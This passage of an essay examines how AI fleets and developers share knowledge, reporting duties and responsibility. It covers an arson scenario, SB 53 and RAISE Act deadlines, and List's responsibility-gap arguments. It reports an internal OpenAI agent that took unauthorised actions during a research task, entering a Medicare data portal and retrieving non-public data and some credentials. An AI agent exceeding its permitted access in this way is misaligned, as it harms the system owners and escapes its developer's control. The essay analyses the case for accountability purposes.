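If the instances cannot report, each one only has to handle its own conversation well. That may include asking why the customer wants the alarms off, though an arsonist would presumably lie. The company then has to decide whether the danger justifies creating a way to combine the clues.

*If they can report but nobody reads the reports,* an instance that records its clue has done its part, as Yuri did when he sent his memo about the cracking brake pads. An instance that learns that its reports go unread should use another channel if the company has approved one, and can decline the riskier requests. It has good reason not to improvise beyond that, because with only one clue it would be wrong about the customer 19,999 times out of 20,000, and AI agents that bypass their permitted channels whenever the stakes seem high are difficult to oversee. The company is at fault because it set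 up the channel and didn't read the reports.

What the company owes therefore depends on how it runs the fleet:

| Arrangement | What the company owes |
|---|---|
| Isolated chats | A serious decision about whether the danger justifies keeping records, and instances that handle openly risky requests well |
| Shared memory or coordinator | Reports that contain facts as well as verdicts, and somebody who acts on the alerts |
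| Searchable logs | Searches for dangerous combinations, often enough to be useful and within what it has promised customers about privacy |

A company that keeps logs has more evidence within reach, so it may acquire obligations that a company without logs lacks. That gives companies a reason not to keep them. List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka that would remove this choice. They want autonomous systems to carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened in an accident. In a fleet, such recorders would help to prevent accidents only if somebody also compared their data before an accident happened.

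### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. In a company as large as OpenAI, different people may each have known part of what happened.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. In Australian time, it went as follows:

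| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
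| 19 September | By now the Prime Minister's office has heard, nine days after the email |

The agent was an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's account and press reports, the agent's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised.

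A single agent carried out the access, so the record of its run contained what OpenAI needed to identify the incident, and the evidence was not split among several members. For almost two months, nobody at the company picked that record out of what OpenAI described as billions of training and evaluation runs. By 12 August the security team had found it and could have warned Services Australia without learning anything from anyone else. The email went out 29 days later.

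It is less clear who else at OpenAI knew. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and Marles said that Altman did not mention the incident. Altman may not have known about it. If he didn't, that would affect whether he should be blamed, but this still would not be a case of split evidence, because the security team already had what it needed to send a warning.

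The evidence on whether this was a break-in was partly split, so answering that question required information from both OpenAI and Services Australia. OpenAI knew what its agent had done, but Services Australia was better placed to know what it had meant to make public. Bot Mutiny reports an analysis by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, which found that a 2025 upgrade to the portal had enabled guest access. The agent may partly have been using access that the site's code gave visitors.

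That was a reason to write to the agency sooner. OpenAI has said that it meant to finish investigating before reporting to the agencies in full, and has conceded that it should have told them what it knew sooner. Waiting did not produce a settled account. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but according to Bot Mutiny's summary, the company's later public post said that the model had retrieved some.

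OpenAI was also the only party that could easily see a pattern. Its models had reached the systems of at least four Australian government bodies, and each body's records would have covered only its own site. A developer with logs can check them for such access. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Anthropic told the same parliamentary inquiry that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems.

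OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to the inquiry on 6 October, when, in the words of The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), OpenAI conceded it had "botched" its handling of the incident. Nobody seems to have wanted an apology from the agent. But unlike the four instances in the arson case, the agent can't be excused on the ground that other instances had the missing facts. If it isn't to blame, that is probably because it isn't a moral agent or didn't understand what it was permitted to do.

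### Whose knowledge starts the reporting clock

Two American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents by a deadline, so it matters when a developer counts as knowing about an incident.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a developer of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

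The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting from a "determination" that one has occurred or from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, confirms this wording and gives 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date.

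Under both laws, the developer's knowledge is what counts, and the developer is nearly always a company. New York's law defines "person" to include individuals, companies and groups of persons acting in concert. Neither law's reporting section specifies whose knowledge within a company counts as the company's, or whether to combine what several employees know.

Suppose four employees each learn one fact, on 1, 2, 3 and 4 March. Together the facts would convince any reasonable person that a critical safety incident has occurred. On 25 March a manager reads all four employees' notes and realises this. The deadline depends on whether a court adds up the employees' knowledge, as the instruction in the Bank of New England case did:

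| Law | Deadline if the court adds up what employees know | Deadline if one person must have all the facts |
|---|---|---|
| California | 19 March | 9 April |
| New York | 7 March | 28 March |

"Discovering" most naturally describes what the manager does on 25 March, so the later date seems the better reading in California. New York's wording is stricter in one respect. The facts need only be *sufficient* for a reasonable belief, so a developer that has learned them can't put off the deadline by failing to draw the obvious conclusion. This addresses poor reasoning but leaves open whether a company has learned four facts when four employees have each learned one.

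Suppose an AI monitoring program combines the four notes on 10 March and puts an alert in a queue, where nobody reads it until 25 March. It is unclear whether the company learned the facts on 10 March. A functionalist about group knowledge would say this depends on whether such alerts normally guide what the company does. The company plausibly knew on 10 March if it acts on them automatically, but probably didn't if they usually sit in the queue. In the second case, the company benefits from its own neglect.

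New York law partly closes this loophole. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. This creates something like a duty of inquiry, although each company decides much of what that duty requires.

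Neither state's reporting deadline would have helped much in the Medicare case. New York's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or other catastrophic harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California's definition, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), is very similar. OpenAI reported no injuries and no deception of this kind. Even if the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to state offices in California and New York, and neither law would have required it to warn Services Australia.

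*The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would count any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, whether or not it did harm. That might cover an agent that gets into a government server without authorisation, depending on what "loss of control" means.

### The view that instances are only tools

On a simpler view, an AI instance is a tool, a fleet is a collection of tools, and only people and companies have obligations. If four thermometers in four hospital wards each show one patient with a slight fever, we would fault the hospital for not having someone compare the readings, rather than fault the thermometers together for failing to notice an outbreak.

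List accepts this for weaker systems, which he calls "advanced tools". But he thinks a system with enough autonomy is an agent distinct from the people who made it, much as adults are distinct from their parents. Its designers may have shaped its conduct without being responsible for everything it does. The Medicare agent is a better example of autonomy than a thermometer, since it chose a route nobody had asked it to take. A defender of the tool view can reply that a dog also chooses its own route. List agrees that animals are not moral agents, so autonomy alone doesn't show that a fleet can owe anything.

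The main motive for looking beyond people and companies is the fear of a *responsibility gap*. On a definition that List takes from Johannes Himmelreich, there is a gap when three conditions hold:

1. Something that is only minimally an agent does a certain thing.
2. Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
3. A normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

In the arson case with isolated chats, the third condition fails. If four librarians in different towns had each answered one of the customer's questions, none of them would have been responsible for the fire. Human helpers in the instances' position would have had the same excuse, so there is no leftover responsibility to assign to the fleet.

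The third condition is met if a coordinator has all four facts and lets the fourth instance answer anyway. A security guard who did that would be to blame. If the company had also tested the coordinator carefully and had no reason to expect the failure, there may be a gap in responsibility. But List warns against concluding that an AI system is responsible merely because nobody else is. The same reasoning would make a hurricane responsible for damage that was nobody's fault.

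He therefore proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility for it. Where neither is realistic, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault. This would stop a company from avoiding liability by saying "the algorithm did it".

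*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability plausibly fills a responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. This seems right about blame, since an agreement can settle who pays for the fire but can't make a careful company culpable. Payment may be enough to address the victims' losses, in which case the law doesn't need to blame the fleet.

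The tool view is therefore hard to refute as an account of who has obligations in today's fleets, but it leaves out something the company needs to know. Just as a hospital's monitoring can be useless even when each thermometer is accurate, the fleet can help an arsonist even when each of the four instances answers its own customer impeccably. A developer that tests instances one conversation at a time will miss this defect. To find it, the developer has to test what the fleet does when the clues are spread across several conversations.
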